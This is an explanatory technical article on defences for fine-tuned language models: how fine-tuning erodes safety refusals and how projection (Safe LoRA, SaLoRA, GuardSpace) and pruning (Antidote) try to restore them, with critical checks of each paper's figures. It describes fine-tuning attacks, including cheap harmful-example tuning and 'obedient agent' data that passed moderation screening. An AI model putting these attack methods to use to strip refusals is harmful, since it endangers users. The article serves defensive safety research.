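# Projection, pruning and thresholding for keeping fine-tuned language models safe, and what they cost in task performance

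## Why does fine-tuning weaken a model's safety, and what is a hard intervention?

Projection, pruning and thresholding are techniques for repairing a language model after further training has damaged its safety. A large language model produces text by predicting one fragment of a word after another, and its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in tables called matrices. Developers set the weights in stages. They first train the model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model on examples of good answers and on preferences between answers. Part of this later training is safety alignment, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. The result is the aligned model, which the public uses as a chatbot.

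Many organisations want a model that does one job especially well, such as answering questions about their own products. They fine-tune an aligned model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the job. This changes each weight matrix W to W + ΔW. The update ΔW mixes what the model learned from the examples with any changes to its refusals. The repair techniques edit ΔW to remove the damage to refusals, but they may also remove some of what the model learned.

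### Low-rank updates

A complete ΔW is as large as the model, so training and storing it takes a lot of compute and memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a now-standard method that needs less of both. LoRA freezes the original weights and writes the update to each chosen matrix W as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k.

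A full update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries to learn. With r = 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the full update. The reduction can be much larger. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4 on two matrices per layer and cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

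B starts at zero, so BA is zero too, and training begins from exactly the aligned model. After training, the user can add BA to the original weights without slowing the model down, or keep the pair as a small separate file called an adapter. Until BA is added, the whole effect of fine-tuning is contained in a few small matrices separate from the model, and anyone who has them can alter them before use.

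### The damage to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and tested each with 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The percentages below are harmfulness rates, the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

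| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The attack with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five training steps on Llama. The "obedient agent" examples contained nothing toxic. They taught the model a new identity whose first duty was to carry out instructions. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, so providers cannot rely on screening the data. The results in the last two rows surprised people because Alpaca and Dolly are general instruction-and-answer datasets that developers use with no bad intent. These datasets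 did less damage than the other two. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, and later work has found benign data that did little or no harm.

### Why refusals give way

Qi and colleagues suggested that one possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later possible explanations, including that alignment shapes only the first few words of an answer, that safety depends on a sparse set of weights, and that an "elasticity" pulls a model back towards its pre-training.

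*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-supported account so far of why fine-tuning on benign data weakens safety. It argues that the fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but that fine-tuning disturbs the late computation that turns this representation into a refusal. The paper measures safety by the attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Some researchers, including Guo and colleagues, have a judge model decide whether each answer is unsafe, and others search the answers for refusal phrases. A phrase search counts a harmless but incoherent answer as a successful attack, so rates from the two methods are not strictly comparable. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. Using either of two published methods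 to choose the examples that conflicted least with safety still left the rate above 52%.

Several observations favour the routing account. When Guo and colleagues decoded the model's intermediate states into words, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers of the damaged model, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. They also copied the final layer's state from the aligned model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal had led. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because hardly any computation follows the final layer except the read-out into words, so the copy nearly supplies the aligned model's answer. The recovery experiments are stronger evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Starting each answer with a stock apology, without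 further training, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of the model with extensive extra safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with less. An apology can hardly teach a model what is dangerous, so the model must have kept that knowledge after fine-tuning.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that benign data weakens safety when it requires the model to change its behaviour. If an aligned model would at first refuse a harmless prompt, and the training data supplies an ordinary helpful answer, then training pushes the model from refusal to compliance, and this change may carry over to harmful requests. They tested this by adding alarming keywords to harmless prompts. With four keywords scattered through each prompt, the model initially refused 91% of the prompts, and after training on the helpful answers it failed to refuse 69% of a separate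 set of harmful requests. With the same keywords in a block at the end of each prompt, it initially refused 94%, but after training it failed to refuse only 5% of the harmful requests. Apparently the model had learned to ignore the block and kept its general readiness to refuse. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gap is too wide for chance alone to explain.

The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns where the change happens and the other concerns which examples cause it. They are harder to reconcile on ordinary benign data, which Wang and colleagues found only modestly harmful. The training method plausibly explains part of the difference. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the attack success rate after 100 Alpaca examples was 2.4%, lower than before fine-tuning, and it reached 44.8% only after 5,000 examples.

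Harmful data may weaken safety differently. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples shifted the internal directions that carry refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in step with the rise in attack success rate, and concludes that generic forgetting is not an adequate explanation. A shifted refusal mechanism is harder to repair than an intact one that other signals override. Still, both findings are compatible with the idea behind editing ΔW, which is that the aligned model's weights contain working refusals, the update disrupted them, and removing the right part of the update should restore them without new safety training.

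### Who would edit an update, and when

Hard interventions suit companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call fine-tuning as a service in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. Because the company trains the model on examples the customer uploads, it has the update before anyone uses it and can edit it regardless of the customer's intent.

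OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service was used in the 2023 experiments, is phasing that service out. In May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and according to its *Deprecations* page, it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Other companies offer fine-tuning for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes one service in which customers upload a data set, tune a model from a library and export the finished weights. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* describes another, which offers LoRA or full training.

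The other likely users are people who adapt open-weight models on their own machines or download adapters that others have shared. For them, an edit protects only against weakening the model's safety by accident, because someone who wants the refusals gone will leave the edit out.

Defences can act before, during or after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a developer can harden the aligned model against later damage. During training, a provider can mix in safety examples or restrict how the weights move. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. After training, a developer can edit the finished update. Most projection and pruning methods work at this stage, including Safe LoRA, which projects the updates of selected layers, and Antidote, which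 sets weights it scores as harmful to zero.

The boundary is not strict, since *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a projection into the training itself, so that the adapter cannot alter the model's response to a sample of harmful prompts. Editing the model after training has the practical advantage that it does not require control over the training. In the tests in Li and colleagues' survey, defences from one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

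### Energy, subspaces and projectors

Suppose an update had only two entries, 3 and 4. We can draw it as an arrow that runs 3 units right and 4 units up. Its energy, the sum of the squared entries, is 9 + 16 = 25. For a real update, the sum includes every entry of ΔW.

A subspace is a flat set of directions through the origin, such as a line through the origin in the drawing. In a weight matrix, a subspace may have dozens or hundreds of dimensions, out of thousands. An orthogonal projector P sends any arrow to the nearest point of the subspace by dropping a perpendicular. If the horizontal line is the "safe" subspace, P turns (3, 4) into (3, 0) and discards (0, 4). The remaining part has 36% of the energy, or squared length (9 out of 25), and the discarded part has 64%. The two energies always add up to the total because the parts are perpendicular.

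If the safe line is instead at 45 degrees, the nearest point to (3, 4) is (3.5, 3.5), which has energy 24.5, so the projector keeps 98% of the energy. For the same update, how much survives depends entirely on the line's direction. In general, if the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, then P = UUᵀ, and PΔW is the update with every column projected onto that subspace.

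Energy measures the size of what an edit keeps, which is a poor guide to how much that part helps with the task. The first projection keeps 36% of the energy, but it would keep everything the model learned for its task if all of that were in the horizontal entry, and none of it if all of that were in the vertical entry.

Methods commonly derive a safe subspace from the alignment difference V, which is the aligned model's weights in one layer minus the base model's. They use the main directions of V to represent safety training. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) use V this way in *CSULoRA*, but concede that it may be noisy or incomplete and may mix safety with other things the model learned in the same training stage.

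Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, object to the idea of a fixed safe subspace. In their theory, safety depends on a few directions in which small changes to the weights do great damage. Fine-tuning for an unrelated task may start out perpendicular to all of them, but the curvature of the training objective bends its path towards them. Early in training, the loss of safety then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. A projection chosen at the outset reflects only the model's state at that point. However, the theorem is conditional, and its crucial premise is that the bending is strong enough. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity concentrates in a few directions, but did not measure the bending, which they say still takes too much computation. Their score for overlap between an update and the sensitive directions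 separated dangerous from safe data fairly well under full fine-tuning, but showed no clear relation under LoRA. The objection is also weaker against an edit made after training, because that edit acts on the whole accumulated update, including any change caused by the bending. Such an edit still relies on a fixed estimate of which directions matter for safety.

### Hard and soft interventions

A hard intervention keeps, removes or replaces each part of the update entirely. For example, projecting (3, 4) onto the horizontal line keeps the 3 and sets the 4 to zero. Pruning sets chosen weights, or a layer's whole update, to zero and keeps the rest. A threshold is the cut-off score that determines where such an edit applies. With a cut-off of 0.50, layers that score 0.49 and 0.51 are treated in opposite ways, even if such a small difference in score means little.

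A soft intervention shrinks parts of the update without removing them entirely. For example, halving the vertical part gives (3, 2) and keeps 52% of the energy. Whether an intervention is hard or soft depends on what it does to the parts into which the method divides the update, and the difference may not be visible in individual weights. Projection onto the tilted line changed both entries by only half a unit, but it was still a hard intervention because it removed everything perpendicular to the line.

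### The charge against hard methods

CSULoRA, which proposes a soft correction, criticizes "hard interventions such as projection, pruning, thresholding, or additional training objectives" in its abstract. It says these can suppress unsafe changes but "may also remove task-relevant information or require extra tuning". Zhang and colleagues make the broader complaint that methods applied after training do not balance safety and task performance well. Both groups were presenting a rival method, so their criticisms are worth checking.

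One item in the CSULoRA list, an additional training objective, is not a hard, all-or-nothing edit. It is a term added to the quantity that fine-tuning minimises, such as a penalty on movement in directions thought to be unsafe. It acts during training, usually by degrees, and deletes nothing from the finished update. It may still need extra tuning, because someone has to choose the weight of the penalty.

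The criticism is also worded too loosely. Almost any edit *may* remove something useful, and the "or" means that the criticism applies to any method with an adjustable setting, even one that doesn't reduce task performance. It needs to be split into two separate questions to be worth testing.

A hard edit can delete some of what a model learned in fine-tuning. The share of task gain lost measures this by dividing the accuracy lost to the edit by the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the edit lowers it to 75%, the share is 5/20, or a quarter. This is more useful than the raw drop in accuracy, because a loss of two points is trivial if fine-tuning added forty but erases the whole gain if it added two. A share above one means that the edited model does worse at the task than the model did before fine-tuning, and a negative share means that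 the edit improved accuracy. When fine-tuning has added almost nothing, the divisor is close to zero and the share is meaningless.

The other question is what a method requires of its user. The user must choose settings, such as a threshold or the number of layers to prune, and needs data to choose them. The user may also need access to other models. For example, they can't compute V for an aligned model if the developer never released its base version.

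## How does projection restore safety?

Safe LoRA applies a projection once, after the adapter has been trained. Two later methods, SaLoRA and GuardSpace, build the projection into training, so the adapter has to learn its task within the permitted directions.

### Safe LoRA step by step

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the alignment difference V. They suppose that an update endangers safety when it points away from the directions in which alignment moved the weights, and that bringing it back to them will restore refusals. For each weight matrix that has an adapter, the user takes four steps:

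1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to obtain V.
2. Build from V a square matrix that will act on the update.
3. Multiply the update ΔW by this matrix.
4. Compare the product with the original update. If the two point in sufficiently different directions, use the product; otherwise leave the update alone.

The comparison in step 4 uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. Multiplying ΔW = BA on the left changes only B, so the result is an ordinary adapter of the same size as before. The method needs no data and no further training.

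Hsu and colleagues give two versions of the matrix in step 2. The exact projector is P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the standard formula for projecting onto the column space of V, which is the set of all linear combinations of V's columns. If the columns are perpendicular and of length one, VᵀV is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to VVᵀ, the same form as the projector UUᵀ from earlier.

The inverse in the middle is slow to compute, so they also propose C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which omits the inverse. Here ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of V's energy. On an H100 graphics processor, C took 0.0086 seconds to compute and P took 2.17 seconds, about 250 times as long. If those times are for one matrix, P would still take less than two and a half minutes for all 64 matrices they edited in Llama-2-7B-Chat, two in each of its 32 layers. The time saved is therefore a weak reason to prefer C, but C also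 scored slightly better in their tests.

Hsu and colleagues also built V without a base model, by fine-tuning the aligned model on a few harmful examples and subtracting the resulting weights from the aligned ones. The edited models scored almost the same with either V. A user whose model has no public base version could use this method, but would need to collect some harmful data.

### What the two formulas do to an update

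The calculations in this part follow from the paper's formulas, but Hsu and colleagues do not report them. They use the standard fact that any matrix V has a set of perpendicular output directions, each with a strength σ called a singular value, and that the squares of the singular values add up to V's energy.

Suppose first that V is square and invertible, so that every σ is above zero. Then (VᵀV)⁻¹ equals V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, and

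P = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I,

the identity matrix. The columns of V reach every direction, so the "safe" subspace is the whole space and the exact projector changes nothing. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues edited in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and a square matrix with no special structure is almost always invertible. P can remove something only if V's columns miss some directions, for instance because V has more rows than columns or because alignment left whole rows of the matrix untouched.

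The faster operator C multiplies the part of the update along each of V's directions by σ²/‖V‖, which can be any non-negative number. C is therefore not a projector, because applying it twice does not have the same effect as applying it once.

For example, let V be the diagonal matrix diag(0.3, 0.4), and let ΔW be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which has energy 1 + 1 = 2. The norm ‖V‖ is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so C = diag(0.09/0.5, 0.16/0.5) = diag(0.18, 0.32). The edited update CΔW equals C, and its energy is 0.0324 + 0.1024 = 0.1348. C therefore keeps about 7% of the original energy, while P, which is the identity here, would keep all of it.

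The cosine similarity between the original and edited updates is (0.18 + 0.32)/(√2 × √0.1348), or 0.96. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores size, so it does not reflect the loss of 93% of the energy. If the entries of V were a tenth as large, C would keep 0.07% of the energy and the cosine would still be 0.96. A layer with that score would not be edited under the cut-off of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used on dialogue data, or under 0.5, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues give as the default in the released code. But a layer just below the cut-off could lose nearly all of its update.

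Projection is likely to shrink updates to real layers far more than in the example. For a square V with n rows, the multipliers σ²/‖V‖ average ‖V‖/n, which is the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If alignment moved a typical weight by 0.001, the average multiplier is also 0.001. In that case, if the update's energy is spread evenly over the 4,096 output directions, C can keep at most 0.4% of that energy, however V's singular values are distributed.

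An actual update may be concentrated in V's strongest directions, where the multiplier is larger and can even exceed 1. With the same numbers, ‖V‖ is about 4.1, which would be the multiplier if all of V's energy lay in a single direction. Projection is therefore likely to delete most of an ordinary update, but the algebra does not guarantee it.

Hsu and colleagues' rationale for the projection fits poorly with their formula for P. The rationale treats V as a single vector in the space of all possible weight matrices. Projecting an update onto that vector would leave only a multiple of V, and for large matrices this would remove nearly all of an unrelated update. The formula instead projects onto V's column space. If V is invertible, that is the whole space, so the projection leaves every update unchanged.

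They also report that P lowered the harmfulness score of a model fine-tuned on purely harmful data from 4.66 to 1.18, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5. Multiplying by the identity would have left the score at 4.66. Perhaps V was not invertible in the matrices they edited. Rounding error could also explain the result, because forming VᵀV squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. A ratio of ten thousand becomes a hundred million, which is too large for single-precision arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, to invert reliably. A software routine that drops very small singular values would also make P a projection onto only V's stronger directions. The published figures are compatible with any of these explanations.

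Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call Safe LoRA a hard projection, which describes P, at least in intention. Within an edited layer, C scales by degrees, so it is formally a soft intervention by the definitions used here, though it may be strong enough to amount to deletion. The choice of layers is clearly hard rather than soft, since each layer gets either the full edit or none.

### How Safe LoRA performed

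For the main tests, Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on Llama-2-7B-Chat for five passes through each dataset. They had GPT-4 score harmfulness and calculated the attack success rate by searching for refusal phrases. They measured ability with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10, and ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a model's summary shares with a reference summary. Each cell below gives the result for plain LoRA, then Safe LoRA.

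| Fine-tuning data | Ability | Harmfulness score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | MT-Bench 4.54 → 6.34 | 4.66 → 1.055 | 95.76% → 3.03% |
| Alpaca | MT-Bench 5.06 → 5.62 | 2.25 → 1.09 | 86.67% → 6.67% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries + 100 harmful examples | ROUGE-1 50.66 → 49.79 | 2.63 → 1.297 | 45.45% → 8.79% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries | ROUGE-1 49.57 → 50.96 | 1.27 → 1.061 | 9.70% → 3.94% |

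Before fine-tuning, the model scored 6.31 on MT-Bench and 34 on ROUGE-1, with a harmfulness score of 1.058 and an attack success rate of 3.03%.

Hsu and colleagues edited every layer of the model fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples, and all its scores returned almost exactly to those of the original model. Nearly deleting the update would have the same effect. Discarding the adapter would have worked just as well, because the update contained nothing an honest user would want. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter and applied the same edit, the model was again close to the original, with a harmfulness score of 1.05 and an MT-Bench score of 6.40.

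The same test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is more informative because the harmful fine-tuning happened to raise the MT-Bench score, from 5.18 to 5.85. The edit lowered it to 5.05 and brought the harmfulness score to 1.10, against 1.097 for the original model, so the gain disappeared along with the harm. Near-deletion would also explain why a V made from a deliberately damaged model worked as well as one made from the base model, since the choice of V hardly matters if C removes almost everything. Hsu and colleagues ran that comparison on purely harmful data.

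The researchers edited every layer after purely harmful training because the distance between the original and edited updates was larger than after training on Alpaca or the dialogues. They took this as a sign that the model had learned in an unsafe direction. But distance depends on an update's size as well as its direction, so doubling an update doubles its distance from its edited version without changing its direction. On Llama-3, they also used a learning rate ten times higher for the harmful examples than for the dialogues, which would tend to make the update larger whatever the examples contained.

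The Alpaca result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 5.06, so by this measure there was no task gain to protect, and removing part of the update was bound to look good. In their separate comparison of the two operators, Hsu and colleagues list an MT-Bench score of 6.35 and a harmfulness score of 1.05 for C on Alpaca, both very close to the original model's. They do not explain the difference between the two results, though editing more layers in that comparison would account for it. The attack success rate of 86.67% comes from a phrase search, so it probably overstates the damage. The phrase list also contains "Hello!", so a greeting counts as a refusal. The fall in the harmfulness score from 2.25 to 1.09 is the more believable measure of the repair.

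Dialogue summarisation is the only test in which fine-tuning produced a large task gain. Fine-tuning on the mixed data raised ROUGE-1 from 34 to 50.66. With the cut-off at 0.35, Safe LoRA edited 7 of the 64 matrices. This reduced the attack success rate from 45.45% to 8.79% and lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.87 points, about 5% of the gain from fine-tuning.

The test is less informative about projection. Since 57 matrices kept their full updates, it mainly shows that the updates to a few matrices caused much of the harm and contributed little to task performance. It doesn't show whether C separated safe from unsafe changes within the other seven matrices. Setting their updates to zero would be the obvious check. Hsu and colleagues compared Safe LoRA mostly with defences that add examples to the training data. One of these, SafeInstr, added ten safety examples and reached an attack success rate of 10.30%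 with a ROUGE-1 of 50.21, so a user with a few safety examples would have done about as well on this task.

The small loss of task performance may not be real, either. In an appendix, the unedited model scored 46.19 on ROUGE-1 in what appears to be the same set-up, more than four points below its score in the main test, and its attack success rate was 18.18% instead of 45.45%. The loss of 0.87 points is much smaller than that variation. In a more demanding test in the appendix, with 50% harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues edited 34 of the 64 matrices. The attack success rate fell from 80.91% to 10.30% while ROUGE-1 rose from 48.24 to 49.71, which suggests that summarising short dialogues needs only a fraction of what LoRA changes.

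Safe LoRA was less successful on some other models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, editing about 35% of the layers cut the attack success rate on the mixed dialogue data from 20.61% to 10.30% and barely changed ROUGE-1, which went from 49.37 to 49.04. On Google's Gemma, the attack success rate fell from 93.33% to 32.42%, so the model still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests. Its ROUGE-1 dropped from 49.95 to 46.49. The original Gemma had a ROUGE-1 of 32.38, so the edit removed about a fifth of the gain from fine-tuning. A retest by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also found large differences between models.

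### SaLoRA's fixed safety module

If an edit removes a skill after training, the model has no chance to relearn it. If the forbidden directions are blocked from the start, the model may learn the same skill using other directions. Li, Si and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *SaLoRA*. They object that Safe LoRA is unstable, because its performance depends on its settings, and that it needs the base model. SaLoRA uses a sample of harmful prompts instead of V.

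Li and colleagues first looked for the damage in the model's internal states. On the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, they trained a simple classifier for each layer to tell harmful prompts with safe replies from benign ones. After LoRA fine-tuning, the accuracy of the same classifiers dropped by more than 10% in every layer. They conclude that fine-tuning changes the features that trigger a refusal. This can be consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, because a classifier trained on the old features can fail when the same information is represented differently.

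To hold the features in place, SaLoRA inserts a fixed matrix, the safety module, between the adapter and the layer's output. Li and colleagues build it before training, separately for each layer:

1. They run about 300 harmful prompts, together with safe replies, through the aligned model and collect the layer's outputs.
2. They find the 32 perpendicular directions that hold the most energy in those outputs, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
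3. They set the safety module to I − UUᵀ, which removes anything along the 32 directions and keeps everything else.

The adapter then contributes (I − UUᵀ)BA instead of BA, so for a fixed input, training B and A cannot change the layer's output along the 32 protected directions. Unlike Safe LoRA's C, I − UUᵀ is a true projector. In a layer with 4,096 output directions, it blocks changes along fewer than 1% of them. However, fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers that supply each layer's input, so the features can still drift as they pass through the model.

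For the safety tests, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and used Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, to label the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers with rank-16 adapters.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
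| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA nearly matched the original safety of the three Llama models and improved on that of Mistral, which was already poor at refusing harmful requests before fine-tuning. The conditions were favourable, though, because the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful and the test prompts came from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that also supplied the prompts for the safety module. Li and colleagues used separate prompts for the module and the test, but the two sets were of the same kind.

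SaLoRA did not seem to reduce task performance. On eight commonsense tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA at rank 16, 62.3% and 60.5% at rank 32, and 65.7% and 62.8% at rank 64. Most of this advantage comes from one test, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the right ending for a passage from four options. LoRA scored 30% to 33% on it, not far above guessing, while SaLoRA scored 48% to 53%. On the other seven tests, SaLoRA averaged 64.4% and LoRA 64.7% at rank 32. The evidence suggests that the two methods perform about equally, apart from the large unexplained gap on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues do not list the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so the share of the task gain lost can't be calculated.

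An experiment with SaLoRA also gives direct evidence that the projection itself hinders learning. Li and colleagues start SaLoRA's B and A from values derived from the task's training data, whereas LoRA starts from an update of zero. When they gave SaLoRA the ordinary LoRA start, it did worse than plain LoRA on the commonsense tests. They argue that the safety module also projects the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, and that this slows convergence. SaLoRA's published accuracy therefore reflects both the harm from the projection and the benefit of a better start, which makes up for that harm. PiSSA, which also starts its adapter from parts of the existing weights but has no safety module, reached 65.9% accuracy at rank 64, slightly above SaLoRA, but 10.1% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 0.7% of SaLoRA's.

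SaLoRA adds little computing time. Preparing the module and the starting values took 0.12 hours, compared with about three hours for training. The saved adapter is twice the usual size because the user also has to keep the starting values.

Other researchers have had less success with SaLoRA. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce it but left it out of their comparison because it did worse than every other defence they tested. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two models on instruction-following data of which 5% was harmful. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SaLoRA lowered the attack success rate from 60.58% to 40.58%, still far above the original model's 2.69%, and lost about 15% of the task gain. On Gemma-3-4B, it raised the rate from 48.85% to 54.62%. These results may be poor because the safety module was built from 64 safety samples, whereas Li and colleagues used about 300, but the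 harmful training data is an equally plausible cause. Closing 32 directions may be enough to prevent incidental damage from benign data but too little when the data trains the model to comply with harmful requests, since training can still produce compliance through the thousands of directions left open.

### GuardSpace's null-space constraint

The second method, GuardSpace, comes from Zhang and colleagues. It protects the whole output, but only for inputs that resemble a sample of harmful prompts, whereas SaLoRA protects a few output directions for every input.

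Zhang and colleagues first run the sampled prompts through the aligned model and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. They then compute XXᵀ and keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero. These span the null space, the set of directions in which none of the collected inputs has any component. With N as the projector onto this space, the adapter contributes BAN instead of BA. Since NX = 0, BANX is also zero, so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output on the sampled prompts, whatever values B and A take.

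If this holds exactly in every layer, the first layer's output on a sampled prompt is unchanged, so the second layer receives its old input and gives its old output, and so on through the last layer. The fine-tuned model would then begin its answer to each sampled prompt just as the aligned model would. For other harmful prompts, the method relies on their resemblance to the sampled ones.

Taken literally, the formula can delete the entire adapter, which is the opposite of the problem in Safe LoRA. Each fragment of each prompt adds a column to X. Zhang and colleagues used 520 prompts, so even eight fragments per prompt would give 4,160 columns, more than the 4,096 input directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Unless many columns are redundant, they span every direction, no eigenvalue is exactly zero, and N removes everything. Because the adapters did learn their tasks, the method must in practice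 count very small eigenvalues as zero, and the overview diagram in the conference version does mark the retained eigenvalues as approximately zero. The guarantee is therefore also approximate, and it depends on the cutoff chosen for these eigenvalues.

GuardSpace also sets the adapter's starting values to help preserve safety. It splits each weight matrix into components and ranks them by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts. The 128 components that respond least become the trainable adapter, and the rest stay frozen. Zhang and colleagues used another 520 harmful prompts for this step. The method doesn't need a base model.

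In their main test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. One of the tasks was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested the projection and the starting values separately and used a classifier to count the unsafe answers.

| Version | Unsafe answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Plain LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
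| Special starting values only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| GuardSpace (both) | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projection is responsible for nearly all of the safety. These results also show unusually clearly how a hard projection affects task accuracy when it is part of the training. Adding it to the special starting values lowered accuracy from 28.6% to 28.0%, about 4% of the task gain, while adding it to plain LoRA raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.2%. One possible reason for the increase is that a tenth of the training data was harmful, and an adapter that cannot respond to harmful prompts may waste less capacity on them.

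The results held when Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harmful training data from none to 20%. The share of unsafe answers stayed between 1.2% and 3.6% with GuardSpace, but rose from 8.8% to 60.0% with plain LoRA. On Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GuardSpace had 3.2% unsafe answers and 65.4% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 30.0% and 66.4% for LoRA. The original model had scored 49.0% on GSM8K, so GuardSpace lost about 6% of LoRA's accuracy gain. Gemma-2-9B isn't useful for judging this loss, because LoRA fine-tuning lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 77.2% to 69.8%.

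Some of the figures for GuardSpace differ between versions of the paper. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks, the preprint gives an average of 2.40% unsafe answers and 69.75% accuracy, while the abstract-level summary in Zhang and colleagues' conference version gives 2.70% and 64.36%. In both versions, GuardSpace outperforms AsFT, the strongest competing method in the comparison, by a similar margin.

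The method needs enough harmful prompts. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe. Above 220 prompts, the share settled at 4% to 6%, and it made little difference which of three public collections the prompts came from. Zhang and colleagues conclude that 200 to 300 prompts are enough, which a company could gather from public collections in an afternoon. The size of the trainable part needs more care, because unsafe answers rose sharply when 1,024 components were trainable instead of 128 to 512.

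## How does pruning restore safety?

Pruning sets numbers to zero instead of redirecting an update as projection does, so its success depends on which numbers it deletes. Antidote deletes individual weights, while Safe Pruning LoRA (SPLoRA) deletes a layer's whole update. Both repair a model after fine-tuning. Researchers have also used pruning to remove unsafe behaviour learned in pre-training, and to make a model's refusals harder to disable by pruning during safety training.

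### Antidote and the Wanda score

In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tested four earlier defences that act before or during fine-tuning. All four tended to let more harmful answers through when the learning rate was high or when training made many passes through the data, and some tasks need such settings. They reasoned that if certain weights produce the harmful answers, removing those weights should work however they became harmful.

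To find them, they used the Wanda score, which other researchers had introduced in 2023 as a way to shrink language models. If a weight w receives a series of input values x over the course of an example, its score is

|w| × ‖x‖,

averaged over all the examples. Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values, so inputs of 3 and 4 give a norm of 5. A weight scores high if it is large and its input is very active, because it then contributes heavily to the layer's output. To shrink a model, a developer deletes the weights with the lowest scores, which the model can most easily do without. Antidote deletes those with the highest scores on harmful text:

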